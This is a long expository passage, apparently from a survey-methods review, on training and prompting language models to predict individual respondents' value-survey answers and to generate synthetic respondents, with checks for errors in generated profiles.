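Each training example contains some of a person's profile answers, one question with its options, and the person's recorded answer to that question. An example from Halina's row might contain her answers about religion, trust and immigration, a question about whether employers should put citizens first, and her recorded answer, "disagree". The model receives the profile answers and the question with its options, and training lowers the log-loss by making "disagree" slightly more probable for this input.

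One respondent's row can yield many training examples. Halina answered six value questions, including the one about jobs, and any of them can be the target while her answers to the other five form the profile. The profile can also leave out any or all of those five answers, so each target has 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles, and this very short row yields 6 × 32 = 192 examples.

Real rows are much longer, so researchers use only a sample of the possible examples. For each of the 253 value questions in IndieValueCatalog, Jiang and colleagues drew N people from the training group. Each person's answer to the question became a target, and the profile came from that person's other answers. This produces 253 × N examples, or 202,400 when N is 800 and 404,800 when N is 1,600. The training group gave about 22 million valid answers, so even the larger set uses less than 2% of them as targets.

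One shortened sample describes a person who believes in hell, has no confidence in banks and thinks suicide is unjustifiable. Asked whether it is justifiable to claim government benefits you aren't entitled to, this person said yes. Many readers would probably have guessed the opposite. Training on examples like this one should make the model less likely to predict that religious people are strict about everything.

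### What to keep out of training

To test a model on new people, a researcher has to keep all of their answers out of training, both as targets and in profiles. To test it on a new question, the researcher has to remove that question from everybody's row, along with closely related questions from the same battery and any reworded versions. If a researcher held out the polar version of Halina's jobs question but left the refined one in the training data, the model would have been trained on the test question in another form.

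A model that accurately predicts new people's answers may still do poorly on new questions. If a question was in the training data, the model has learned how often people choose each option and which other answers tend to go with it, so it only has to work out where the new person fits in those patterns. For a new question, it can rely only on the wording and whatever it learned elsewhere.

| | Others answered the question in training | Nobody answered the question in training |
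|---|---|---|
| The person's other answers were in training | Kim and Lee, skipped questions | Kim and Lee, never-asked questions |
| The person is new | Jiang and colleagues | Not tested in either study |

Jiang and colleagues kept their 800 test respondents out of training but trained on all 253 questions, including the 108 in the test. Their scores therefore measure how well a model generalises to new people, but not how it would handle a question from outside the World Values Survey. A personalised assistant would often face a new person and a new question together, a combination this test doesn't cover.

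Training also involves choices, such as when to stop, and the test answers must not influence these either. Researchers normally set aside a third group of answers, called the validation set, for making these choices.

### The Individualistic Value Reasoner

Jiang and colleagues call their trained models Individualistic Value Reasoners. They trained each one from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, with two passes through the training examples. They report that training took about 0.9 seconds per batch of eight examples on a machine with eight H100 processors. At that rate, the largest version would have taken roughly 25 hours.

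The versions differ in profile length, the kind of statement they were trained to predict, and the number of examples per question. The team tested every version with 200 profile statements.

| Profile length in training | Statements predicted in training | Examples per question | Polar accuracy | Refined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 0 | 54.34% | 37.97% |
| 50 to 200 | Polar | 800 | 73.59% | 44.08% |
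| 50 to 200 | Refined | 800 | 73.25% | 59.94% |
| 200 | Both | 800 | 73.45% | 58.84% |
| 50 to 200 | Both | 800 | 73.59% | 59.40% |
| Half 50 to 200, half 200 | Both | 800 | 74.29% | 60.23% |
| Half 50 to 200, half 200 | Both | 1,600 | 74.74% | 60.60% |

The kind of statement made the largest difference. A model trained only on polar statements did badly on refined ones, but a model trained only on refined statements did almost as well on polar ones as the model trained on them. This makes sense, because telling "agree strongly", "agree" and "disagree" apart requires knowing which side a person is on. Refined statements are therefore the better choice for a researcher who can train on only one version.

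Varying the profile length had a smaller effect. When test profiles had 200 statements, training on profiles of 50 to 200 statements was better than training on exactly 200 by 0.1 points on polar statements and 0.6 on refined ones. The benefit was clearer with shorter test profiles. A model trained on 200-statement profiles did poorly with fewer statements, and one trained on 50-statement profiles did well with 50 but improved little with more. Combining varied profiles with full-length ones gave the best results, probably because the model was then trained on both limited evidence and the amount used in the test.

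Doubling N, the number of examples per question, added another 0.45 points on polar statements and 0.37 on refined ones. The best models' training examples were split equally among the four combinations of two kinds of profile and two kinds of statement, so each combination went from 200 to 400 examples. More data might still help, but these gains suggest that improvement would be slow.

Training raises the model's score by a total of 20 points on polar statements and almost 23 on refined ones. Some of this gain depends on the starting point, since the same untrained Llama scored 58.20% on polar statements in the team's main comparison of models, perhaps because the prompt was different. Much of the rest could come from learning which answers are popular. But the best trained model beats the most common answer by 10 points on polar statements and 12 on refined ones, which is better evidence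 that it uses the individual's profile. It also beats the best vote among similar respondents by about one point on each version, so the language model adds only a little to conventional matching when the questions are familiar.

Training also made accuracy more even between groups, lowering the Value Inequity Index from 2.97 to 2.22. Accuracy rose by 18 points for South Americans, whose answers the untrained model predicted worst, and by 12.5 points for people in Oceania. But accuracy became less even between citizens and non-citizens. The standard deviation between them rose from 2.44 to 3.51, although this may partly reflect chance if the test group contained few non-citizens.

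### Demographics and value statements after training

Earlier comparisons of demographics and prior answers relied on models that may have been poor at using one of the two inputs. Training each model on the type of input used in its test reduces this problem. Jiang and colleagues trained one model on 800 value-statement examples per question, another on 800 demographic examples, and a third on 400 of each. The scores appear to be for polar statements, since 73.45% matches the polar score of the model trained on 200 statements in the previous table. The two figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published averages.

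| Input in training | Tested with value statements | Tested with demographics |
|---|---|---|
| Value statements | 73.45% | 62.83%* |
| Demographics | 63.81% | 67.42% |
| Half of each | 73.74% | 68.02%* |

When each model received the kind of input it had trained on, value statements were six points better than demographics. Compared with always choosing the most common answer, demographics added 2.5 points and value statements added 8.5. This is the cleanest comparison of the two inputs in the literature covered here, because the base model, the amount of training and the test respondents were the same. For the untrained GPT-4o, the gap on polar statements was only three points, so people's opinions contained considerably more information about them than GPT-4o had used.

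The comparison is incomplete because the team doesn't report how models trained on demographics score on the refined statements, where GPT-4o did better with demographics. The models trained on value statements scored high on these statements, which suggests that the reversal would disappear with training but doesn't prove it.

Each single-input model did poorly on the other input, scoring below the 64.95% that a researcher could get by ignoring the profile and always choosing the most common answer. Learning what trust in strangers implies doesn't necessarily teach a model what being 61 and Polish implies. Training on both inputs fixed this and slightly improved the scores on each, even though the model was trained on only half as many examples of each. But each example in the mixed training seems to have contained only one of the inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would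 do with both in the same profile.

This matters for anyone who uses a model on data that differs from its training data. A company that trained a model on long value profiles, but knew only a new user's age and country, could get worse results than with no personalisation.

### Models trained on one continent

Jiang and colleagues also trained six models, each on respondents from one continent, and tested every model on every continent. The European, North American and Asian models were the best of the six on their own continents. The South American model came second to the North American model on South Americans, and the African model came second to the European model on Africans.

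The team relates these last two results to geographical closeness and influence between regions. That may be right, but the experiment can't distinguish it from other explanations, such as more varied answers in the European training data. The Oceania results show how much variety matters. The respondents there were the New Zealanders, whose answers cluster on few options. Most of the other models predicted their answers well, but the model trained on them did poorly everywhere except Oceania and North America.

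A model trained on data from the whole world matched or beat the continental models on every continent. So Halina would have no reason to choose a European model over a global one, provided the global training data included enough Europeans.

### A list of numbers for each respondent

The Individualistic Value Reasoner receives a person's answers as text each time it makes a prediction. Kim and Lee used a different design in 2023. Their model stores each respondent as an embedding, a list of 50 numbers that training adjusts until it helps predict that person's recorded answers. Two other lists, also with 50 numbers each, represent the question and the survey year. The prediction is

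P(agree) = f(q, r, t),

where q is the question's list, r the respondent's and t the year's. The function f is a small network that multiplies and combines the three lists, so the effect of one can depend on the others. For instance, a person's general outlook may predict their view of working mothers differently in 1977 and 2018.

The lists for respondents and years start as random numbers and gain meaning only through training. The question's list comes from its wording. Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, turns the wording into numbers, and a trained layer reduces these to 50. The team left Alpaca's parameters unchanged, which reduced the computation needed for training and preserved what the model had already learned about language. Without that learning, the system could not handle a question that nobody had answered.

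Kim and Lee took their training data from the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. They made every answer binary, so "strongly agree" and "agree" both counted as 1. Their scores are therefore more comparable to accuracy on polar statements than on refined ones.

Predicting answers for a year when a question wasn't asked is harder to test than predicting answers to a question someone skipped. If the researcher hides random answers, other respondents' answers still show what people thought that year. The test has to hide everyone's answers to the question in that year. The model can then use answers to the same question from other years and answers to other questions from that year. In one application, the team wanted to estimate when attitudes toward same-sex marriage began to change, even though some years had no data.

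The model did almost as well when a whole year of answers was missing as when only one person's answer was. Its predictions also agreed well with polls by other organisations in years when the General Social Survey didn't ask the question. For questions the survey had never asked, its ranking score fell from about 0.86 to 0.70, which Kim and Lee describe as modest. For these questions, the respondent's list still contains information about the person, but the question's list depends entirely on the wording.

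This design represents each respondent with a list of 50 numbers instead of hundreds of answers, but a new respondent has no list. If Halina joined the survey tomorrow, the researcher would first have to train a list on some of her answers, whereas a prompt could include those answers immediately. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use learned numbers to represent people.

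### A small correction for each person

*Aplaud*, a paper from September 2026, stores information about each respondent inside the language model. It trains one shared adjustment on everyone's answers and then a much smaller correction for each person. It does not train a separate copy of the model for each person because a few dozen answers are far too little data for billions of parameters.

The shared adjustment uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to train a large model with fewer computing resources. Much of a language model consists of matrices, or tables of numbers. A matrix W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains almost 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, A and B. If A and B are each 64 numbers wide, together they contain 524,288 numbers.

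After this shared training, a standard decomposition rewrites the product AB as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are 64 patterns that the adjustment detects in its input, the columns of U are the 64 changes that it makes to its output, and Σ holds the strength of the connection between each pattern and its change. For person u, the complete matrix is

W_u = W₀ + sU(Σ + C_u)Vᵀ + α_u β_uᵀ.

W₀, U, Σ, V and the scaling factor s are the same for everyone. The 64 × 64 matrix C_u changes the connection strengths for one person. The last term, made from the vectors α_u and β_u, allows one further change that the shared patterns don't cover.

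In a smaller invented example of what C_u does, there are only two patterns, with strengths of 3 and 1. Halina's correction subtracts 1 from the first strength and links the first pattern to the second change with a strength of 0.5. When the first pattern appears in the input, the shared model makes the first change with strength 3, while Halina's version makes it with strength 2 and adds the second change with strength 0.5. The real patterns have no labels such as "religion" or "trust", though the team found that the patterns separated survey topics slightly better after the shared training than before it.

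For a matrix of this size, C_u and the two lists contain 12,288 numbers, compared with 524,288 for a separate LoRA adjustment. A variant called Aplaud+ compresses C_u further. In a model with 7 billion parameters, each person needs roughly 3 million numbers, or about 0.04% of the total. This is small for a language model but far more than Kim and Lee's 50.

The team tested the method on four waves of the American Trends Panel and on General Social Survey respondents interviewed repeatedly between 2016 and 2020. They chose the 200 people in each dataset with the highest response rates. They turned each person's demographics and ten informative answers into a short prose profile, which stayed in the prompt. They split the other answers, 30 to 48 per person on average, into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The table shows individual accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B, the newest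 of the three base models. GPT-5 had no survey training and received the profile plus the person's five most relevant earlier answers.

| Dataset | Shared LoRA | Separate LoRA per person | Aplaud+ | GPT-5 with five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, gender and leadership | 65.2% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 63.8% |
| Pew, trust in science | 72.1% | 77.0% | 79.4% | 70.0% |
| Pew, family and relationships | 59.8% | 63.0% | 65.2% | 61.7% |
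| Pew, economic inequality | 47.0% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 52.1% |
| General Social Survey | 50.3% | 50.4% | 51.4% | 51.1% |

On the Pew data, the personal corrections improved on shared training by 3 to 7 points. They also did better than a full LoRA adjustment for each person, perhaps because a smaller correction is less likely to overfit a few dozen answers. On trust in science, macro F1 rose from 45.3% with shared training to 72.5% with personal corrections, a much larger gain than in accuracy. Much of that benefit probably came from recognising people who gave the less common answers.

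The General Social Survey results are much weaker. The lead over shared training is about one point, or fewer than ten test answers. With the other two base models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, Aplaud+ scored 39.7% and 46.1%, well behind GPT-5's 51.1%. With Mistral, AdaLoRA, a different form of shared training that uses no personal parameters, scored 56.5%, ten points more than Aplaud+. So personal parameters may not help on every survey.

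Small differences on any of the datasets may not be reliable, because each person has only about three to five test answers and an accuracy near 50% therefore has a standard error of up to two points. The team also tried several starting values for the strength of the last term in the formula and reported the best result. If it used the test answers to choose that value, the scores are a little too high. The comparison doesn't include predicting the most common answer or using nearest neighbours, so it is unclear how much any of these methods improves on simple statistics.

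To test how many answers each person has to supply, the team retrained the corrections on smaller shares of each person's data. On trust in science, where the full training data would be about 30 answers per person, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 72.4% with half the data, barely above the 72.1% from shared training. With a tenth, about three answers, it fell to 69.1%. On gender and leadership, accuracy declined more gently, but training on a fifth of the data, about five answers, was no better than shared training. Two dozen or more answers per person seem to be a sensible minimum, though the 200 people who answered the most questions may not represent everyone else.

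The personal parameters stored much of the information about the individual that the written profile would have supplied, though using both worked best. Removing the profile from the prompt lowered shared training's score with Llama-2-7B on gender and leadership from 63.9% to 45.8%, but lowered Aplaud+'s only from 68.3% to 63.3%.

### Prompting, shared training and personal parameters

Prompting and shared training both supply a person's answers in the prompt, while designs with personal parameters store some or all of the information about a person in parameters specific to them.

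| | Prompting | Shared training | Personal parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | One person's answers | Many respondents' answers, plus the person's own | Many respondents' answers, plus about two dozen or more from the person |
| Main cost | A long prompt for each prediction | One training run, then a long prompt | One training run, then more training and storage for each person |
| New respondent | Works immediately | Works immediately with the same kind of profile | Needs additional training |
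| New question | Works, with uncertain accuracy | Not tested for the Individualistic Value Reasoner | Modest results for Kim and Lee, unclear for Aplaud |

Training personal parameters takes longer as the number of people grows. *Aplaud* reports one to two minutes per person on an A100 processor, so the 93,279 people in IndieValueCatalog would take about 1,600 to 3,100 processor-hours. The largest Individualistic Value Reasoner would have taken about 200 hours on newer processors, and it can make predictions for all of these people. Personal parameters make more sense when the same people return often, as in a panel or an app, because each person's parameters are then used for many predictions. They also make it simpler to delete one person's correction, though that wouldn't remove the person's influence on any shared training.

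A model can be adapted to new respondents who weren't part of the shared training. In one experiment, *Aplaud* used different people for the shared training and the personal corrections. With Llama-2-7B, accuracy changed by less than a point on three of the five datasets. It fell by about one point on the family and relationships dataset and about three points on the trust in science dataset. A company could therefore train the shared part once and add people later, if they were willing to answer enough questions.

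*Aplaud* aims to predict answers to unseen questions, but its description of the data split doesn't make clear whether the shared training included other respondents' answers to the test questions. If it did, the result is weak evidence of how well the model would predict answers to a question that no survey has asked. Prompting a stronger model may work better for such a question, since survey training gives a small model its greatest advantage on the questions it was trained on.

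### Choosing an option and holding a conversation

A high score on held-out answers doesn't show that a model can follow a value profile in open conversation. The Individualistic Value Reasoner chooses one of a few prepared statements, and the prompt for *Aplaud* requires a single letter without an explanation. Kim and Lee's model outputs only a probability, so it can't converse. In each case, the survey sets the issue and the possible positions in advance.

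In conversation, the model would have to work out when a person's opinions are relevant and how to use them. Suppose Halina, a survey respondent, asks for help with a letter to her council about a plan to reserve jobs for citizens. A model might correctly predict that she disagrees with the plan and still write a letter that supports it, or one that opposes it for reasons she would reject. If she asks how many foreigners work in her town, the model might wrongly let her opinions affect its answer. Neither mistake would change the model's accuracy on the survey.

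Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that survey questions are static and abstract, and that even a good model of somebody's values is difficult to apply to a system's behaviour. The *Aplaud* team did test longer text, but on different data. They trained the method on people's product reviews, research abstracts and news headlines, then scored from 0 to 1 how much the words in the generated text overlapped with what the person had actually written. Compared with shared training, Aplaud+ raised the overlap from 0.365 to 0.382 for reviews and from 0.368 to 0.390 for abstracts, and hardly changed it for headlines. This suggests a slightly better match to a person's subject matter or style, but the overlap doesn't measure whether the text expressed the person's values.

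A more relevant test would give a survey-trained model Halina's profile and ask it for advice, arguments and letters on subjects related to her held-out answers. Raters who saw only the replies would try to infer those answers, and Halina or somebody like her would judge whether the reasons in the replies were acceptable. The test should also give the same profile and requests to the model without survey training, because training a model to select survey options could fail to change how it converses, or even make its conversation worse.

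## Generating complete respondents and answers to new questions

To write Halina's letter to the council, a model might need opinions that aren't in her row, such as whether foreign workers should have to pass a language test. A researcher can generate these answers and add them to her persona seed to make a longer synthetic profile. Unlike predictions of held-out answers, generated answers become part of the model's later input, and they can't be scored because nobody recorded the true answers.

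When a model predicts Halina's held-out answer about jobs, its input contains only information she gave. Suppose it wrongly predicts that she would put citizens first, and the researcher adds this prediction to her profile before asking about language tests. The model now receives the mistake in the same form as her real answers, so it may also predict that she wants strict tests. The finished profile could be coherent but inaccurate. Errors accumulate even when they don't affect later predictions. If each of ten generated answers independently has a 70% chance of being right, all ten will be right for only about 3% of people (0.7¹⁰).

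### Correct shares, wrong combinations

A researcher who only wants a realistic population, and doesn't need to predict Halina's own answers accurately, still has to get the combinations of answers right. Wu and Xiao cite a Pew survey from September 2019 in which 52.1% of respondents had credit-card debt and 40.6% had a car loan. All four populations below match those two shares. The first row shows the real population, and the others are calculated from the shares.

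| Population | Both debts | Card debt only | Car loan only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 28.0% | 24.1% | 12.6% | 35.3% |
| The two debts are unrelated | 21.1% | 31.0% | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Smallest possible overlap | 0% | 52.1% | 40.6% | 7.3% |
| Largest possible overlap | 40.6% | 11.5% | 0% | 47.9% |

If p and q are the shares of people with each debt, the share with both can be anywhere from max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q). Checking each question separately can't narrow this range. A bank that used the third population to estimate how many customers have both debts would conclude that none do.

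Two answers generated separately can still be related, because both depend on the same profile. But any connection that remains among people with identical profiles is lost. In this survey, the researchers also knew who had investments outside a retirement account. If they drew the two debts separately within each investment group, using the real shares, 21.2% of people would have both, hardly closer to the real 28.0%.

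### Separate and sequential completion

The obvious remedy is to generate one answer, add it to the profile, and then generate the next. Wu and Xiao compared this sequential completion with separate completion, using Jev, the model that exaggerated the effect of "traditional values" in an earlier test. Each case has three yes-or-no style questions, A, B and C. The real shares for A are the starting point, and Jev supplies the rest:

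separate: P(a, b, c) = r(a) × q(b | a) × q(c | a)

sequential: P(a, b, c) = r(a) × q(b | a) × q(c | a, b)

Here r(a) is the real share of respondents who gave answer a, and q is a probability from Jev. Wu and Xiao multiplied out the probabilities for all eight combinations instead of drawing simulated people, so random variation in the draws doesn't affect the comparison.

Error here is the total variation distance, as in the SHARE study. In a separate test on four pairs of questions, telling Jev the real answer to A reduced the error for every pair. The error fell from 13.3% to 4.7% for savings and retirement accounts, and from 23.4% to 12.0% for expectations about race relations and public schools. Adding an answer Jev had generated was less reliable, as the odds ratios between B and C show. The further an odds ratio is from 1 in either direction, the stronger the connection.

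| Generated answers (B and C) | Real respondents | Separate | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement account and medical debt | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Credit-card debt and car loan | 3.28 | 1.04 | 1.69 |
| State of race relations and how to improve them | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

In the first case, both methods lost most of the connection, and their overall scores hardly differed. In the second, sequential completion recovered some of the connection and reduced the total error from 15.3% to 13.5%. But it put the share with both debts at 16.1%, even further from the real 28.0% than separate completion's 16.9%, and the share with a car loan ten points too low. The lower total error would have misled a researcher interested in people with both debts.

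In the race case, sequential completion made the connection far too strong and raised the error from 23.1% to 30.7%. The generated answers weren't the only cause, since Jev's predictions for C also got worse when it received people's real answers to B. The three cases show that researchers can't assume sequential completion will help, but they were hand-picked, so they can't show how often it does.

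### What reversing the order reveals

The order in which a program fills in two missing answers shouldn't matter. Suppose a model gives card debt a probability of 50%, and a car loan 60% for people with card debt and 20% for people without. Then 30% of people have both (0.5 × 0.6), and 40% have a car loan (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2). If the program fills in the car loan first, the model should give it a probability of 40%, and then give card debt 75% for people with a car loan (0.30 / 0.40). But the model handles each request separately, so its probabilities may be inconsistent.

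Jev's didn't. Reversing the order changed 8.8% of the generated population in the debt case and 11.9% in the race case.

This disagreement sets a minimum for the error, even if nobody knows the truth. Let P and Q be the populations from the two orders, T the real population, and D the total variation distance between P and Q. Changing P into T and then T into Q is one way to get from P to Q, and it can't be shorter than the direct route:

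D ≤ distance(P, T) + distance(T, Q).

The two distances on the right sum to at least D, so at least one population must be D/2 or more from the truth. At least one of the orders therefore has an error of 6.0% or more in the race case and 4.4% or more in the debt case. A researcher who will accept an error of up to 5% can reject the pair of orders as soon as D exceeds 10%, but can't tell which order is worse.

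The bound is useful because it can be computed without human answers to B or C, but it is weak. In the race case the real errors were 30.7% and 24.2%, several times the minimum. Agreement between orders is also weak evidence of accuracy, because separate completion gives the same result in either order by construction and still had an error of 23.1% in the race case.

### Simulated people who are too consistent

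Jev made some connections too weak and others too strong. Models given a person's demographics and party mostly seem to make connections too strong. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* tested three model families on three American surveys and found that correlations between answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as among real people. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026 that gave all of a persona's answers in one reply.

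Raising the randomness of the output or telling the model that people hold mixed views lowers these correlations, but largely by adding noise. With these changes, one open-weight model's simulated people repeated their answers with 33% to 59% of the reliability of real people asked again after ten days. The paper's method instead gives each persona a few fixed, randomly drawn departures from its party's usual views. Compared with other methods at the same level of reliability, it had the smallest correlation error in all six combinations of model and survey, although the error was still larger than between two samples of real people.

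Those departures make a population more realistic but don't describe anyone in it. Halina's seed already contains real departures, such as her favourable view of immigration. This is a reason to expect answers generated from seeds to be less excessively consistent than answers generated from demographic personas, but the experiment didn't include profiles with recorded answers.

A language model may also be unnecessary if people have already answered the questions. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a 68-question survey about work in the role of Lithuanian employees, using the profiles of 100 real respondents. They combined six measures, including answer shares, correlations and reliability, into one score. The best model scored 0.81, and the 100 respondents' real answers scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that reproduces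 each question's answer shares and the correlations between questions, scored 0.82. The copula was fitted to other respondents' answers, so it can't predict answers to a question that nobody has answered.

### One model for shares, another for combinations

Training on complete questionnaires is a more direct way to teach a model which answers go together. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) proposes FullRespondent-LLM (FR-LLM), a method that uses two trained copies of a small open-weight model.

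1. The share model learns from one question at a time. Given a person's background, it assigns a probability to each answer, and averaging these over a group gives the group's predicted shares.
2. The respondent model learns from whole questionnaires. It predicts each answer from the background and the same person's earlier answers, with the questions in a random order. It then generates 16 complete candidate questionnaires for each person.
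3. A program reweights the candidates until their shares match those from the share model, and draws the final respondents from them. It never edits an individual answer.

In symbols, if P(y) is how often the respondent model produces questionnaire y, the final frequency is

Q(y) ∝ P(y) × w₁(y₁) × w₂(y₂) × … × wₘ(yₘ),

where each option of each question has its own weight w. Among all populations with the required shares, this one is closest to P, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An invented example with two debts shows the effect. The respondent model's candidates have card debt in 40% of cases and car loans in 30%, while the share model predicts 50% and 40%.

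| Questionnaire | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Both debts | 20% | 29.1% |
| Card debt only | 20% | 20.9% |
| Car loan only | 10% | 10.9% |
| Neither | 50% | 39.1% |

The shares now match, and the odds ratio is 5 both before and after reweighting. With more questions, reweighting also preserves the odds ratio between any two of them among people who give the same answers to all the others. If the respondent model has learned the wrong connection between questions, reweighting preserves that error too.

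Huang and colleagues tested the method on 21 questions about personal values from the European Social Survey and 12 from an international survey of teachers. The table shows the results for the values survey with Qwen3.5-9B, on 12 questions that were not in the training data. The first column is the error in Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly answers to related questions rise and fall together. The other columns are Jensen–Shannon divergences from the human answers, and lower is better in every column.

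| Method | Error in alpha | Error in shares | Error in combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey training | 0.507 | 0.075 | 0.124 |
| Trained and run question by question | 0.363 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Trained and run in a fixed sequence | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| Respondent model alone | 0.076 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| Full FR-LLM | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.021 |

Question-by-question simulation gets the answer shares right but makes related answers far too independent. Simulating answers in a fixed sequence corrects much of this but makes the shares less accurate. FR-LLM avoids this trade-off and had the smallest errors in alpha and in answer combinations in all 12 tests. The tests covered two surveys, two models, and new questions, new countries or both. The fourth row suggests that most of the gain over a fixed sequence comes from how the team trained the respondent model, with a smaller improvement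 from the reweighting.

When trained on 1,000 respondents instead of 28,268, the method had an error in combinations of answers of 0.022, compared with 0.042 for question-by-question training on the same people, so it doesn't need an enormous survey. But these combinations mostly cover the two or three questions that measure one value, which are much easier to reproduce than a respondent's full set of answers. The tests in new countries used familiar questions, so a copula could have been competitive there, but the comparison doesn't include one.

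The profiles in these tests contained background facts such as country, age and education, but no recorded answers. Since the respondent model accepts earlier answers as input, a researcher could give it Halina's real answers and generate only the rest, but nobody has reported how well that works.

### Questions that nobody has answered yet

New questions make the problem harder because there are no human answer shares to match. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested this case on the Baltimore Area Survey. They simulated each of the 1,271 people who answered in 2025, using their demographics and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then answered the 22 questions planned as additions to the 2026 survey. The team published its predictions in July 2026, before the survey began, so the model can't have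 memorised the results.

The 1,161 people who answered in 2026 were a new sample, so the study can show whether the simulated population resembled the real one, but not whether any simulated resident matched the real person it was based on.

The aggregate results were mixed. Half of the predicted averages were within 0.06 of the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1. But the predicted answers varied too little, and their distribution differed from the real one in a statistical test on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of the simulated residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real residents. Only 4% of the simulated residents knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real residents.

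The team mainly wanted to know whether simulations can help choose questions before a survey goes out, so they compared rankings. A designer might want to drop questions that nearly everyone answers the same way and keep those that separate groups. The last column below shows how well two random halves of the real sample agreed.

| What the team ranked the questions by | Correlation between simulated and real rankings | Correlation between two halves of the real sample |
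|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variety of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between employed and unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The simulation ranked the averages fairly well and was excellent at predicting the gap between city and county. It failed to predict how much the answers to a question would vary, which a survey designer would need to know to spot a question that everyone answers alike. Copying the variation in answers to the most similarly worded 2025 question did better, with a correlation of 0.43. For race and employment, the simulation often got the direction of the gap right but couldn't tell which questions had the largest gaps. The employment result needs some caution because it passed the preregistered threshold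 only after the team corrected an error in the code that read the model's answers.

Including old answers in a profile can also lead a model to treat changeable facts as permanent. Seven of the questions that GPT-4.1 answered had also been in the 2025 survey, six of them outside the main set of 22, and the simulated residents repeated their 2025 answers every time. This worked for six questions about transport problems, because the real averages hardly changed. For the seventh, the repeated answers implied that 64% had opened a window in the past day, when the real figure was 37.5%.

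Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) can say more about individuals in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* because their Dutch panel surveys the same people repeatedly. They built profiles from answers given before 2023 and compared predictions with 500 people's later answers to the panel's regular questions. With no profile, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers. The best result was 53.6%, from Gemini 3 Flash given background facts, a summary of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers in full. With only the background facts, Gemini matched 51.5%, so years of earlier answers added about two percentage points.

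The shares improved much more, with GPT-5.4's average divergence from the human distributions falling from 0.530 with no profile to 0.306 with the fullest one. But when Jia and colleagues sorted real and simulated people into clusters by their answers, the two sets of clusters barely matched. On a measure where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means chance agreement, nine of the 12 settings scored 0.00 and the best scored 0.13. Predictions were also least accurate for people with unusual patterns of answers, which a real seed is supposed to preserve.

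### Checks before expanding a seed

These results suggest some tests to run before anyone turns 800 seeds into 800 long profiles.

1. **Rehearse on answers that exist.** Hide ten or twenty real answers per person, generate them all without revealing any, and compare the result with the real rows. Then repeat the test with real earlier answers in place of generated ones. The difference shows how much damage the model's own errors do.
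2. **Score the combinations that matter.** If the profiles will represent devout people who favour immigration, count how many there are in the real and generated data. For a broader check, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compare tables of correlations between questions, and test separately whether the right pairs go together and whether the connections have the right strength. They calculate the correlations from group averages, so a researcher with individual rows should also calculate them person by person.
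3. **Change the order.** Generate the answers in at least two orders and calculate D. If D/2 is larger than the error the project can tolerate, there is no need to collect human answers to know that something is wrong.
4. **Run it twice.** Generate each profile again with reworded questions. If the new answers change much more often than people's do, some of the variety is noise.
5. **Try a method without a language model.** If other people have answered the questions, fit a copula, or copy the whole block of missing answers from the most similar real respondent. Copying a block from one person keeps combinations that somebody really held.
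6. **For training data, test on people.** Train one model on generated rows and another on real rows, and have both predict real people's answers. Huang and colleagues did this for the values survey and found a log-loss of 1.421 with generated questionnaires and 1.411 with real ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's result was far worse. Models trained on synthetic respondents had an average R² of −0.14 on real people, so they did worse than predicting the average for everyone, while training on real answers gave 0.28.

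When a question has no human answers, only the third and fourth checks are possible. A pilot survey of even a hundred people would make the others possible.

### Marking what the person said

Generated answers look exactly like real ones once they are in a profile. Wu and Xiao distinguish them by calling a recorded human response an "observed answer" and a response with a probability from the model a "generated answer." A longer profile needs slightly more detailed labels because it may also contain summaries and invented events. Halina's profile might look like this:

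| Statement | Origin | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration has been quite good for Poland's development | Recorded | Her answer to the survey question |
| She is open to newcomers | Summarised | A model's reading of that answer |
| Foreign workers should not need a language test | Generated | Probability 0.58, from her nine recorded facts |
| Employers should not have to offer language courses | Generated | Probability 0.64, from the nine facts and the generated answer above |
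| She volunteers at a parish food bank | Invented | No survey question |

Researchers should store the label with each statement, not in a note about the whole file, because people copy and shorten profiles. For generated statements, it helps to also keep the model's version, the prompt, the full set of probabilities and a list of the statements in the input. That list shows that the fourth statement depends on the third, so if Halina later says that she does favour a language test, the researcher can find and delete both. If the statements are merged into a backstory or prose profile, the labelled list should remain the master copy.

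The labels also determine how each statement can be used. Only recorded answers can serve as held-out answers, because scoring a model against generated ones measures its agreement with another model. Using a generated answer as a training target trains the new model to imitate the old one, including its mistakes. Ten profiles expanded from Halina's row still represent one respondent, so they don't increase the sample size, and all ten should go in either the training data or the test data.
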